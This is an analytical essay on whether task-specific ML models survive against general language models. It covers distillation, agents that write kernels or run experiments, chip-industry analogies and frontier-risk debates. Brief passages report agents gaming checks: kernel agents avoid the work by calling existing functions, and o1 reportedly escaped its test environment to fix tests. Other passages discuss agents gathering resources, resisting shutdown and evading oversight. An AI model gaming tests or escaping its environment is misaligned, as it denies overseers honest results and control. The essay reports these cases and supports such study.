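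*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* reports that the job-search ranker improved as LinkedIn increased its labeled pairs from 200,000 to 8 million, after which more labels made no difference. In two successive live tests on job alerts, the share of poor matches in the top ten results fell by 28.9% and 50.9%. The same model graded the training examples and counted the poor matches, so these figures mostly show that the ranker learned to imitate it. The number of daily LinkedIn users, a more independent measure, rose by 0.12% and 0.13%.

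The language model's labels cover only relevance. To predict clicks, LinkedIn trained another model on its private logs. With only the search and the posting as input, that model had a ROC-AUC of 0.607, lower than the old ranker's 0.649. Adding members' profiles and recent activity, and more tuning, raised it to 0.677. The live ranker learns from both models.

Apple got a similar live result in App Store search. In *Scaling Search Relevance*, Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that a pretrained model with 30 billion parameters matched human graders poorly, with an F1 of 0.38. A model a tenth of the size, fine-tuned on Apple's human grades, reached 0.80. Apple used the smaller model to label millions of pairs of searches and apps, then added these to its existing ranker's training data. In a worldwide A/B test, the share of search sessions that led to a download rose by 0.24%.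 The gain was largest for rare searches, where Apple has few clicks to learn from.

### How labeling errors reach the small model

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) reports that a language model's grades matched human grades exactly in 73.7% of cases and came within one point in 91.7%. The effect of the remaining errors depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern.

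Suppose a language model labels a million pairs of job searches and postings, and a tenth of the pairs involve searches for entry-level jobs. In half of these entry-level pairs, the posting is suitable but asks for "0–2 years of experience" without using the words "entry level", and the model wrongly rejects it. The model labels the other half correctly. For all other searches, it mislabels 3% of pairs at random.

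| Share of all pairs | Language model | Small model trained on its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 2.7% | close to 0% |
| Entry-level mistakes | 5% | 5% |
| Total mistakes | 7.7% | about 5% |

With this many examples, the small model can average out the random mistakes and become more accurate than its teacher. But it learns the entry-level mistake as if it were a rule, and more labels of the same kind won't correct it. If engineers test the small model against the language model's labels, they will measure 97.3% accuracy, when the true figure is 95%.

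A human check of 400 random pairs would reveal the problem. About 40 pairs would be for entry-level searches, and the language model would have mislabeled about 20 of them, compared with about 11 of the other 360. But if the mistake affected only one pair in 1,000, the sample would contain no affected pairs two times out of three. The company should take extra samples from unusual kinds of search and have people grade them without seeing the model's answer.

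Clicks alone would be a poor substitute for these checks. During one incident at LinkedIn, the automatic grader recorded a 40% rise in poor matches in a week, while the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications barely changed.

### Embeddings as features

A ranker can use a language model's stored embeddings of product descriptions as inputs, much as Stripe's task models use embeddings from its payments model. The embeddings are called "frozen" if engineers don't update the language model while training the ranker.

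*L2Rec* (2026) describes a month-long test on a social platform with about 1.5 million daily users. Engineers fed a language model's embeddings of users and items into the existing recommendation system and changed nothing else. Click-through rose by 9.24% and replies by 3.15%. The engineers had first adapted the language model to the platform, so an off-the-shelf model might help less.

Other live results provide little evidence about general models. *SAGA* (2026) reports 5.05% more clicks on one part of a service and no significant change on another, but its frozen embeddings came from a domain model of user actions. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) reports that Autodesk's new recommendation system beat a set of hand-written rules, but the language-model features were switched off during the live test.

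A ranker that uses embeddings can fail when the supplier changes the model that produces them. Suppose a ranker has learned the weights (2, −1), and a posting's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). The posting's score is 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1. A new version of the embedding model might rotate every embedding by 90 degrees, which turns this one into (−0.6, 0.8). The ranker would then give the posting a score of 2 × (−0.6) − 0.8 = −2. A similarity search that uses only new embeddings would still work, because rotation doesn't change the distances between them.

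The company therefore has to recompute all its stored embeddings and retrain every model that uses them. LinkedIn's search covers up to 1.3 billion documents. If each has 500 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model would need about 4,800 accelerator-hours to process them, or roughly \$10,000 under the earlier cost assumptions. Retraining and testing the models that depend on the embeddings could easily cost more. LinkedIn can run two embedding models side by side and move traffic over gradually. A company that buys its embeddings from a supplier may also have to switch by the supplier's deadline.

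Engineers can ask a language model for readable features, such as whether a text analyzes its subject in depth. If they later switch to another language model, it can fill in the same categories, though it may apply them differently. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports "substantial financial gains" in live tests of two click-prediction models but doesn't give a figure. The added features made the models considerably more complicated to run, and engineers had to monitor error rates in real time.

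### Code for Meta's chips

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as looking up embeddings, on a particular kind of chip. Meta ranks ads with more than 1,500 models, which run on chips from NVIDIA and AMD and chips it designs itself. According to *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper from Meta, an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for a new chip. If a chip lacks a kernel that a model needs, Meta may have to do part of the model's work on separate servers. Doing so raised one model's P99 latency from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

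Meta's KernelEvolve agent uses a language model to write candidate kernels. Other software compiles each one, compares its output with that of a trusted version and measures its speed. The language model uses the results to write better candidates, and the search can cover hundreds. No public model has been trained on code for Meta's own chips, so the agent also looks up passages in the chips' manuals. An engineer chooses the operation, the chip and the performance target.

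Meta's announcement of *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent increased an ads model's inference throughput by over 60% on NVIDIA GPUs, in hours instead of weeks. The same traffic would then need about 38% fewer GPUs. Training throughput for another ads model rose by over 25% on Meta's own chips. General models are therefore also making specialized models cheaper to run, so the cost gap between them is closing more slowly.

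Automatic tests have to rule out shortcuts. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that wrote working kernels for 481 of 568 operations on Meta's chips. Such systems often avoid writing the kernel by calling an existing function or passing the work to another processor, so the engineers added a program that rejects such code.

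### Agents that run experiments

Improving a ranking model is harder to automate than writing kernels, because each version takes hours to train and a better offline score may not change what users do. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 a month to improve the Meta model that suggests searches when a user taps the search bar. In each round, the agent typically proposed seven changes, wrote the code and trained the seven versions in parallel. It kept the ones that beat an unchanged copy by a set margin.

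Google and the Chinese company NetEase have also published results from live products. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at YouTube that also start and stop live tests. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes NetEase's agents for a gaming-community app.

| Company | Experiments | Live result | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,097 in a month, 30% kept | 0.23% more searches | Set the goal, redirect the search, review the final model, run the live test |
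| Google (YouTube) | On the order of 100 a week | Average gain larger than 64% of recent manual launches | Supply the initial idea, review live results |
| NetEase | 1,586 over several months, 4–5% kept | Nine launches with positive results | Set goals and limits, choose candidates for live tests, approve launches |

Meta's new model also made the page appear more slowly, which the agent's goal didn't penalize. In an earlier version of the project, engineers had to replace a goal that rewarded very easy predictions, and redirect the agent after eight failed attempts at the same kind of change. The month of experiments used about 360,000 GPU-hours, or \$720,000 at \$2 an hour. The language models can cost far less than the training runs. YouTube spent about \$20,000 on them in six months, and NetEase cut the cost to about 50 US cents per experiment.

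Many of the changes Meta's agent kept may have passed by luck. The engineers based the margin a change needed to pass on the average difference between training runs of the same model. If those differences follow a bell curve, a useless change would pass about 21% of the time, so about 230 of the 1,097 changes would have passed even if all were useless. The agent kept 325. The live test is good evidence that the final model was better overall, but not that each change helped.

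Zhang and colleagues call a related problem the "KEEP ratchet". Once an agent accepts a change that scored well by chance, later experiments build on it, so the mistake stays in the model. NetEase's system could accept a change after a single run, and its optional adjustment for noise was off. Repeating the training run before accepting a change would reduce the problem but require more computing.

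Agents also reduce the number of engineers each model needs. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) reports that three engineers using the agent proposed improvements to eight ads models, work that used to take two engineers per model. An engineer must still approve the agent's computing budget. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, tested agents on basic questions about operating one of Meta's models. An agent with Meta-specific knowledge and tools scored 68%, compared with 16% for one with only general machine-learning tools and 8% for a language model without tools.

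These results are the strongest support so far for Drexler's claim that developing services could become a service. But the agents improved existing models, for which people had already collected the data, defined success and built the testing system. Turning a new business problem into a working model would be a harder test. In these cases a general model also does the development, which fits Barnett's account. However, Meta uses records of KernelEvolve's work to train smaller models that specialize in writing kernels, so specialized models may eventually do some of the development work too.

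### Dependence on a common source

A small model trained on a language model's labels keeps working if the language model's supplier goes out of business, and so does one whose code an agent wrote. A ranker that buys embeddings from the supplier would soon have trouble, because it couldn't get embeddings for new items. All three can contain errors from a general model, even if the model running in production is specialized.

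Suppose ten job sites each wrongly hide 5% of suitable postings. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hide the same suitable posting is about one in 10 trillion. If all ten learned from the same language model and copied its errors exactly, they would all hide the same 5%. Real sites would fall somewhere in between, because they use different rubrics and data.

Using a different language model may not avoid shared errors. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) studied which facts about a user are relevant to a response. Each human annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while several language models marked 40–60%. The models agreed substantially with one another but much less with people.

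Describing the task better may help more than changing models. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that the description of what the searcher wants affected agreement with human graders more than the choice of language model did. Companies that write their own rubrics and check them against their own experts are therefore less likely to share errors than companies that use a generic prompt.

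Cheaper development could also increase the number of specialized models. After a 13-fold fall in the general model's price, the shop in the earlier text-classification example would need more than 50 years to recover the cost of a small classifier. If an agent cut the engineering cost from \$10,000 to \$1,000 and a language model supplied the 5,000 labels for about \$3, the shop would break even in about three and a half years. A company with ten times as many messages would break even in just over four months.

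Large companies may also use agents to improve models they currently neglect. Gao and colleagues say that Meta's engineers have time to try only a few of the possible improvements, and expect agents to be most useful for models that rarely get expert attention. But agents could also make it easier to merge many task models into one domain model, so easier development may not increase the number of separate models.

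## The comparison with general-purpose and special-purpose chips

Chip makers have faced a similar choice between specialized and general products for more than fifty years. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel to help redesign a calculator. Intel built a programmable processor and implemented the calculator's functions in software, rather than making a chip that did only what the calculator needed. Since then the industry has sometimes favored standard chips and sometimes custom ones. If AI follows the same pattern, today's move towards general models could later reverse.

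### Makimoto's wave

Tsugio Makimoto, who joined Hitachi's semiconductor division in 1959, noticed in 1987 that the chip industry seemed to change direction about every ten years. The British magazine Electronics Weekly named the pattern after him in 1991. Makimoto (2013), in *Implications of Makimoto's Wave*, extends it to 2027:

| Period | Direction | Typical products |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1967 | Standard | Interchangeable transistors |
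| 1967–1977 | Custom | Chips for calculators and watches |
| 1977–1987 | Standard | Microprocessors |
| 1987–1997 | Custom | Chips designed for one application |
| 1997–2007 | Standard | Chips that customers program after manufacture |
| 2007–2017 | Custom | Phone and tablet processors such as Apple's |
| 2017–2027 | Standard (forecast) | Large, flexible chips for many uses |

Makimoto explains the pattern as a pendulum. Custom chips are faster, use less power and cost less per unit. Standard chips have lower initial costs, reach the market sooner and adapt to more products. The further the industry moves toward one kind of chip, the more customers want the advantages of the other.

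The evidence for Makimoto's pattern is thin. He relied on his own experience rather than measurements of how many chips were custom, and he had only three decades to draw on when he proposed it. His categories are also loose. He counts field-programmable chips as standard, although he describes them as "standardized in manufacturing but customized in applications".

The current decade is just as hard to classify. Google, Amazon, Meta and others have designed their own AI chips, which looks like customization. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) note in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* that NVIDIA's GPUs have supplied much of the computing for AI in data centers. Either label would fit a GPU, which is special-purpose compared with an ordinary processor and general-purpose compared with Google's chips.

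### Why general processors won, and when they stop winning

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) offers an economic explanation that doesn't depend on a fixed cycle. Many kinds of users buy general-purpose processors, and their spending pays for better ones, which attract more users. A custom chip may start out faster, but general processors soon catch up.

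Electric motors, by contrast, went from general-purpose to specialized. Around 1917 the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a home motor for \$11.50 that could drive several appliances. Motors improved too slowly for one design to be both powerful enough for a blender and cheap enough for a small fan, so manufacturers eventually built a different motor into each appliance.

Thompson and Spanuth thought that processors were starting to shift from general-purpose to specialized designs, as motors had. The performance per dollar of general-purpose processors improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. As users switch to specialized chips, fewer customers remain to pay for the next general-purpose processor, which slows progress further.

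Their break-even condition compares one special chip with a series of improving general processors that costs the same. If the special chip starts out $S$ times as fast, general processors improve at a yearly rate $\lambda$, and the money would pay for $T$ years of them, the special chip is the better choice when

$$S\ge\frac{(1+\lambda)^T-1}{T\ln(1+\lambda)},\qquad T=\frac{m}{2}\left(1+\frac{F}{\kappa N}\right)$$

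The right side of the first formula is the average speed of the general processors over those years, relative to the first processor. In the second, $m$ is how long people keep a general processor (4 years), $F$ is the fixed cost of the special chip (\$30 million), $\kappa$ is the cost of making each chip (\$50), and $N$ is the number made. A general processor costs twice $\kappa$ because its price also covers a share of its fixed costs.

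| Initial speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% a year | Value of $T$ | Chips needed at 8% a year | Value of $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 17 years |
| 10× | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 46 years |
| 100× | 83,000 | 16 years | 15,000 | 82 years |

When general-purpose chips improve more slowly, special-purpose chips become worthwhile at much lower volumes. But by the second formula, a run of 27,000 chips pays off only if buyers use them for $T = 46$ years, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip.

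A large data center can avoid this problem by buying fewer chips. Under the same cost assumptions, 31,600 special chips, each ten times as fast as a general processor, cost \$31.6 million, the same as the 316,000 general processors they replace. The argument is therefore stronger for a few companies with enormous demand than for many small buyers.

Special chips also need new software. Thompson and Spanuth assume \$11 per line of code, which adds about \$1 million for a program of 100,000 lines and \$500 million for one as large as Microsoft Office. A company that has already paid for this software has a reason to stay with its special chip even if general processors start improving faster again.

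### Google's and Meta's chips

Google discussed special hardware in 2006 but decided against it, because the few programs that could use it could run on spare capacity at almost no cost. In 2013, the company projected that three minutes of voice search per person per day would require it to double its data centers. Engineers then designed and deployed the first TPU in 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) found that the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster at inference than an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU of the same period.

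The TPU fits Thompson and Spanuth's argument, since Google alone had enough demand to cover the fixed cost. But the chip was less specialized than the models it ran. It ran models for search ranking, translation and the Go program AlphaGo, because their computation is mostly matrix multiplication. Google also made it flexible enough to run networks that didn't exist in 2013. Later TPUs could also train models, including large language models.

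Meta also designed its own chips, called MTIA, after finding that GPUs weren't always efficient for recommendation (Meta, 2023). According to TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, the first chip did well on small ranking models but worse on larger ones, and Meta decided not to use it widely.

Meta's second AI chip succeeded. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cut the total cost of buying and running the hardware by an average of 44% compared with GPUs. That average covers only the models Meta has moved to the chip, and models that don't suit it can stay on GPUs. The chip also runs newer recommendation models, including HSTU, that Meta developed after finalizing the chip's design.

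A 44% saving doesn't last long if GPUs keep improving. At that saving, GPUs cost about 1.8 times as much for the same work. If the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.5 a year, as Epoch AI's figures imply, new GPUs would match the chip on cost in about 17 months. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) explains that chips often reach production two years after the projections behind their design, by which time the models may have changed. The company now reuses modular parts so it can produce a new chip about every six months.

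Meta uses the MTIA 300 to train recommendation models. Embedding tables can hold over 99% of such a model's parameters, and Meta spreads them over many chips, which must constantly exchange data. Meta (2026) reports that, for a model with 150 billion parameters on 40 chips, communication was 3.9 times as fast as on an equivalent GPU cluster. The gain for training as a whole is smaller. If communication took half of the training time on GPUs and didn't overlap with computation, training would be about 1.6 times as fast.

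The next three versions of Meta's MTIA chip can run any of the company's models, but Meta plans to use them mainly for generative AI into 2027 (Meta, 2026). Memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model can generate text, so Meta doubled it between the MTIA 400 and 450 and increased it by another 50% for the 500. Reuther and colleagues describe the same shift towards memory bandwidth across the industry.

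These chips are special-purpose hardware, but they make general models cheaper to run. A trend towards specialized chips is therefore not evidence of a trend towards specialized models.

Software remains a burden for special-purpose chips. In *Triton for MTIA*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the compiler they had to write from scratch so that developers could program Meta's second chip in Triton, a language designed for GPUs. About 60 types of production model now use the compiler. Agents such as KernelEvolve should reduce this work for later chips.

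### The break-even condition for models

For models, the fixed cost $F$ is the cost of building a task model. Suppose the general model costs $c_G$ per request today and gets cheaper by a factor of $g$ each year, while the task model's cost per request stays at $c_S$. If both are equally accurate, the task model saves money until the two costs meet, after $t^*=\ln(c_G/c_S)/\ln g$ years. With $V$ requests a year, the savings cover the fixed cost if

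$$V\left(\frac{c_G-c_S}{\ln g}-c_S\,t^*\right)\ge F$$

The table uses the earlier text-classification prices of \$600 and \$8 per million requests. A fixed cost of \$15,000 covers engineering and 5,000 labels, and \$1 million might pay for a small team.

| Yearly fall in general-model price | Years until costs meet | Requests a day needed, \$15,000 model | Requests a day needed, \$1 million model |
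|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1.7 | 190,000 | 12.6 million |
| 5-fold | 2.7 | 120,000 | 7.9 million |
| 1.5-fold | 10.6 | 30,000 | 2.0 million |

General processors improved at about the slowest rate in the table when they were improving fastest. General models are getting cheaper much faster than that, so on cost alone, companies should now build task-specific models only for very large volumes.

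The shop in the earlier example, with 20,000 messages a day, could recover the cost of a \$1,000 classifier in about three and a half years, but only if the general model's price fell 13-fold once and then stayed the same. If the price kept falling 13-fold a year, the shop would save only about \$70 before the general model cost the same to run as the classifier.

Higher accuracy can justify a task model even if the general model becomes free. If a \$15,000 task model saves the shop a tenth of a cent per message by avoiding mistakes, the shop gains \$7,300 a year and recovers its money in about two years. A fraud model that learns from a bank's private records can have this accuracy advantage.

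### Where models differ from chips

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) estimates that developing a new chip costs \$30 million to \$80 million and takes two to three years. A task model can cost a few thousand dollars, and a company can copy it for almost nothing. A finished chip also stays at the same speed while general processors improve, whereas LinkedIn could distill a new ranker from each better language model. Specialized models can therefore benefit from progress in general models, which makes them more likely to survive it than the custom chips of the 1990s were to survive progress in general processors.

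General models also gain new abilities, whereas general processors mostly gain speed. An ordinary processor can already do any calculation that a special chip can, given enough time and memory, so the choice between them depends on cost and performance. A general model may be unable to read a scanned invoice at any price one year and do it well the next. It may never be good at predicting which of a bank's payments will be disputed unless it has the bank's records. The break-even condition doesn't cover either case because it assumes that the general and specialized models are equally accurate.

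The funding cycle is different too. AI developers who moved to GPUs took away demand that would have helped fund better ordinary processors. Most companies that detect fraud or rank ads with their own models never paid to use a general model for those jobs, so they take little revenue from the developers of general models. The downward spiral that Thompson and Spanuth describe therefore has no obvious counterpart here.

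### The hardware lottery

Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. One example is capsule networks, an alternative to the usual image-recognition networks. They rely on operations other than the large matrix multiplications that AI chips do best, so they run slowly and researchers can try fewer versions. Hooker warns that specialized chips make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path". *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the warning to generative AI, where chips tuned for transformers could hold back text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps.

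Something similar may be happening in recommendation. Kuaishou's transformer-based OneRec gets about 2.6 times as much arithmetic out of the same GPU as the company's older ranking models, which helps it in a cost comparison even if each operation is no more useful. The chips may therefore explain part of the move from many task models to large transformers. Meta can design its own chips around its embedding tables, but a small retailer has to use the hardware on the market.

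The opposing view is that deep learning won because it kept improving with more computing power, and that shared hardware lets new ideas compete on equal terms. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind reply on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that researchers might never notice a better idea if it needed a different chip. They would add flexibility to successful chips, as NVIDIA did when it made graphics processors programmable.

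The available chips favor transformers over other designs, whether the model is general or specialized. Meta's ads model and a chatbot, for example, can benefit from the same chips.

### Predictions and possible refutations

Makimoto's wave gives the riskier prediction. If companies began moving to general models around 2023, they should start returning to specialized ones around 2033, whatever happens to prices.

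On Thompson and Spanuth's argument, when companies return to specialized models depends on how fast general models improve. They should return when general-model prices fall more slowly, starting with the steady jobs with the most requests. Since prices fall fastest for newly reached levels of performance, jobs that general models have done well for years, such as sorting customer messages, should move to small models before newer jobs do.

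The comparison would be refuted if the fall in general-model prices slowed for a long time and companies still didn't return to specialized models. For example, prices might fall by less than a factor of 1.5 a year for five years while companies with tens of millions of requests a day still replaced cheaper, equally accurate task models with general ones, even though cost should favor task models most under those conditions. If prices instead keep falling 13-fold a year and companies still build many new task models for small volumes, running costs can't be the reason, and better accuracy from private data would be a more likely one.

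## Whether the persistence of specialized models bears on frontier AI risk

Banks and advertisers may keep their specialized models for decades. Some people would find that reassuring about frontier AI, the most capable systems, which might one day act in ways that nobody can control. The argument has three steps:

1. A bounded service is easier to test than a general agent and less likely to pursue goals of its own. (An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal.)
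2. Companies keep choosing bounded services because these are cheaper or work better.
3. Advanced AI can therefore keep this form, since few people will have a strong reason to build anything more dangerous.

Companies' use of specialized models for payments, ads and weather is evidence of what they choose. It doesn't show that bounded services are safe, or that their popularity would stop a few developers from building powerful general agents.

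### Drexler's safety case

Drexler gives several reasons to expect bounded services to be safer. Developers can test a component, such as a vision system, on its own and then keep using the version they tested. They can also restrict what information it receives and retains. And the harder they optimize a system for a bounded task, the less computing it should use for anything else.

A common worry about advanced agents is that almost any goal gives them a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts this for systems that persistently pursue unlimited goals, but argues that finishing an assignment on time and within budget is a limited goal. For large projects, he proposes that competing models suggest plans, other models criticize the plans, people choose among them, and specialized systems use fixed resources to carry out the parts.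 He thinks collusion would be difficult because some of the models are assigned to find fault with the others.

The critics are useful only if they don't share the planners' blind spots. Barnett expects most AI systems to descend from a few base models, which would make shared blind spots more likely. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, he adds that a small number of developers would be easier to control, which might roughly cancel out the added risk.

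Drexler's safety case depends on limits to what a system can do, whatever kind of model it contains. UpDoc's language model doesn't set the insulin dose, while Google's specialized cooling controller acts without waiting for a person. Companies could therefore retire many specialized models and still offer bounded services, or keep them all and give them more freedom to act.

### Proposals for powerful tools

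Drexler expects ordinary incentives to favor services, though he also recommends that developers stick to services. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, doesn't want to rely on incentives. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he calls for closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, and for building trustworthy tools instead.

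In one chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre sorts systems by autonomy, generality and capability. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable. Aguirre considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying, and those with two more useful but riskier. He argues that nobody should build a system that has all three to a high degree.

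Aguirre would require any tool with some autonomy to come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a justification for that number. Tests alone can't easily rule out rare failures, so he hopes for mathematical proofs of properties such as a person's ability to shut the system down. When he wrote, such proofs were practical only for short programs and simple properties.

He admits that his plan would delay cures for diseases. Specialized models are useful evidence of how much we would lose by giving up general agents. They already do well at forecasting weather, detecting fraud and predicting protein structures, so the loss in those areas would probably be small. It would be larger in programming, where companies already use agents heavily.

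Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, express a similar preference for different reasons. They question whether even humans are truly general, and consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. If they are right, developers have less reason to aim for generality, but some may do so anyway.

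### The typical model and the most capable one

Even if nearly all AI systems are narrow, most of the danger may come from the few that aren't. Suppose the world has 990 narrow models and ten general agents. Each narrow model has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance. The total risk is about 1%, and the narrow models contribute only about 0.01% of that risk despite making up 99% of all models. If companies built another 990 narrow models, the agents' share of all models would halve, but the total risk would hardly change.

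In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo says he thinks highly capable services would be much less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe. But he expects agents to overtake services eventually because they would have a more efficient internal structure and put more effort into improving themselves. He therefore wants technical researchers to concentrate on agents. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5.

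In 2019, Drexler thought people would probably build such agents unless someone actively prevented it. He expected highly capable services to come first and to help people design, monitor and defend against the agents that followed. This works only if the services are capable enough to defend against those agents. Having many specialized models for unrelated tasks, such as forecasting sales, would not help. The order of events also looks less favorable now, because the leading AI companies sell the same general models both as assistants and as agents.

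### Whether agents outcompete tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* disputes the idea that people will keep choosing tool AIs, which give answers and leave the action to people. One of Branwen's arguments is economic. A person who has to approve every step becomes the bottleneck as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes 50 minutes of computing and 10 minutes of human review. An AI a hundred times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 10.5, and then removing the reviewer cuts it to half a minute.

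The reviewer may also stop improving the results. In chess contests where people teamed up with programs, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Branwen writes, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to work on each question can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also always decline to act, so it should be able to do at least as well as any tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

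That last argument leaves out the cost of running the agent, which can be far higher than that of a task model for a job like ranking posts. The argument is stronger for open-ended work, such as research or running a business, where the next useful step depends on the result of the last one.

Branwen acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. The British financial survey fits this so far, since most firms had deployed agents but few used them for steps such as initiating payments.

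*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. o1 was still working on its assigned task, so the incident is better evidence that such systems take unexpected steps than that they have their own goals.

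The supplement also points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. This counts against Drexler's 2019 claim that general agents offer "no compelling value". He can reply that today's agents mostly perform assigned tasks, which makes them services in his sense. But if services include agents that work for days with broad access to a company's systems, classifying an agent as a service gives little reassurance about its risks.

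### Whether combined services would act like an agent

Ngo argues that Drexler's plan faces a dilemma, because powerful services are each hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He doubts that people can divide difficult work neatly. For example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he wrote his essay, so he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing.

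Industry experience partly supports him, since Waymo and ByteDance both replaced separate models with larger shared ones. However, the merged models still only drive cars or rank products. Companies can consolidate a great deal within one domain without producing a general agent.

Ngo also describes how services could become an agent through a series of sensible business decisions. A company might get strategic advice from one AI service and use others to carry it out. Once the chief executive can no longer improve on the advice, the company has little reason to keep a person in that position. Someone could then connect the services directly and give the combined system a goal, such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

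Even without such a goal, something has to combine services for new tasks. Ngo thinks an overseer that did this well would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to plan over long periods, and could use the services for its own ends if it had any. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, they disagree mainly about whether such an overseer could compete with a less limited one.

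Drexler recognizes part of the problem. He wrote in his 2019 report that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that linked services might develop agent-like behavior by accident. *Orchestrating Intelligence* later warns that a model specialized in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities itself. Drexler suggests restricting what the coordinator knows and which services it can use, and monitoring the traffic between them. The number of narrow models in use is poor evidence about whether companies would keep these restrictions when a rival drops them.

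### What specialized models do for general agents

Specialized models can make general agents more capable, as AlphaFold did for the agents in the nanobody project. Agents can also help build new specialized models, as at Meta and YouTube, but they can't recreate a bank's record of which payments were fraudulent on their own. To use that information, an agent has to go through the bank, which can log its requests and refuse some of them.

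Specialized models can also obstruct an agent. Suppose an agent attempts ten fraudulent payments and the bank's model stops 30% of such payments. If the outcomes are independent, all ten succeed only about 3% of the time. But an agent can learn from refusals. If it finds a kind of payment the model always misses, it can keep making such payments until customers complain and the bank retrains the model.

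For many other activities, the number of specialized models is irrelevant. An ad ranker neither helps nor hinders an agent that searches for security flaws in software. The effect on risk therefore depends on which specialized models exist and who controls access to them. A few biological design models or intrusion detectors could affect risk more than thousands of sales-forecasting models.

### Harms from specialized models themselves

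Narrow models can do harm without any general agent. Drexler warned in 2019 that AI services could empower malicious people and make products more addictive. Aguirre likewise expects feeds that already hold people's attention to become content that AI generates for each person.

There is strong evidence that recommenders change what people do. In Kuaishou's randomized tests, a new recommender increased the time people spent in the company's apps. Branwen notes that YouTube switched from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for its effect on users instead of the accuracy of its predictions. Even a very narrow model can therefore learn to influence people.

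It is harder to show that this influence is harmful. During the 2020 US election campaign, academic researchers working with Meta moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not change measurably. The experiment couldn't measure the effect of years of ranking on a whole society, since everyone else kept the usual feed.

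Finance has precedents for automated and correlated failures, though they mostly involve older software. In August 2007, several hedge funds with similar quantitative strategies lost heavily within days as funds sold the same shares. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost over \$400 million in under an hour, too fast for people to limit the damage. Banks that rely on the same modern prediction model, such as TabPFN-3, could also share its errors. There is no well-documented case of a shared machine learning model causing a financial crisis, so the mechanism is better established than the size of the risk.

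Biological design models could do the most harm of any specialized models, though the public evidence for this risk is also the weakest. The abilities that help researchers design medicines could also help someone design something dangerous. No publicly known attack has used one of these models, so concern rests mainly on tests of their abilities and on expert judgment. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill. But a biological model can be dangerous if misused, even if it isn't general and has no goals, so the safety argument for bounded services doesn't cover misuse.

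### How the law separates general from specialized models

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk uses and also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. It defines these models as ones that display significant generality, competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test, under which a model normally counts if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

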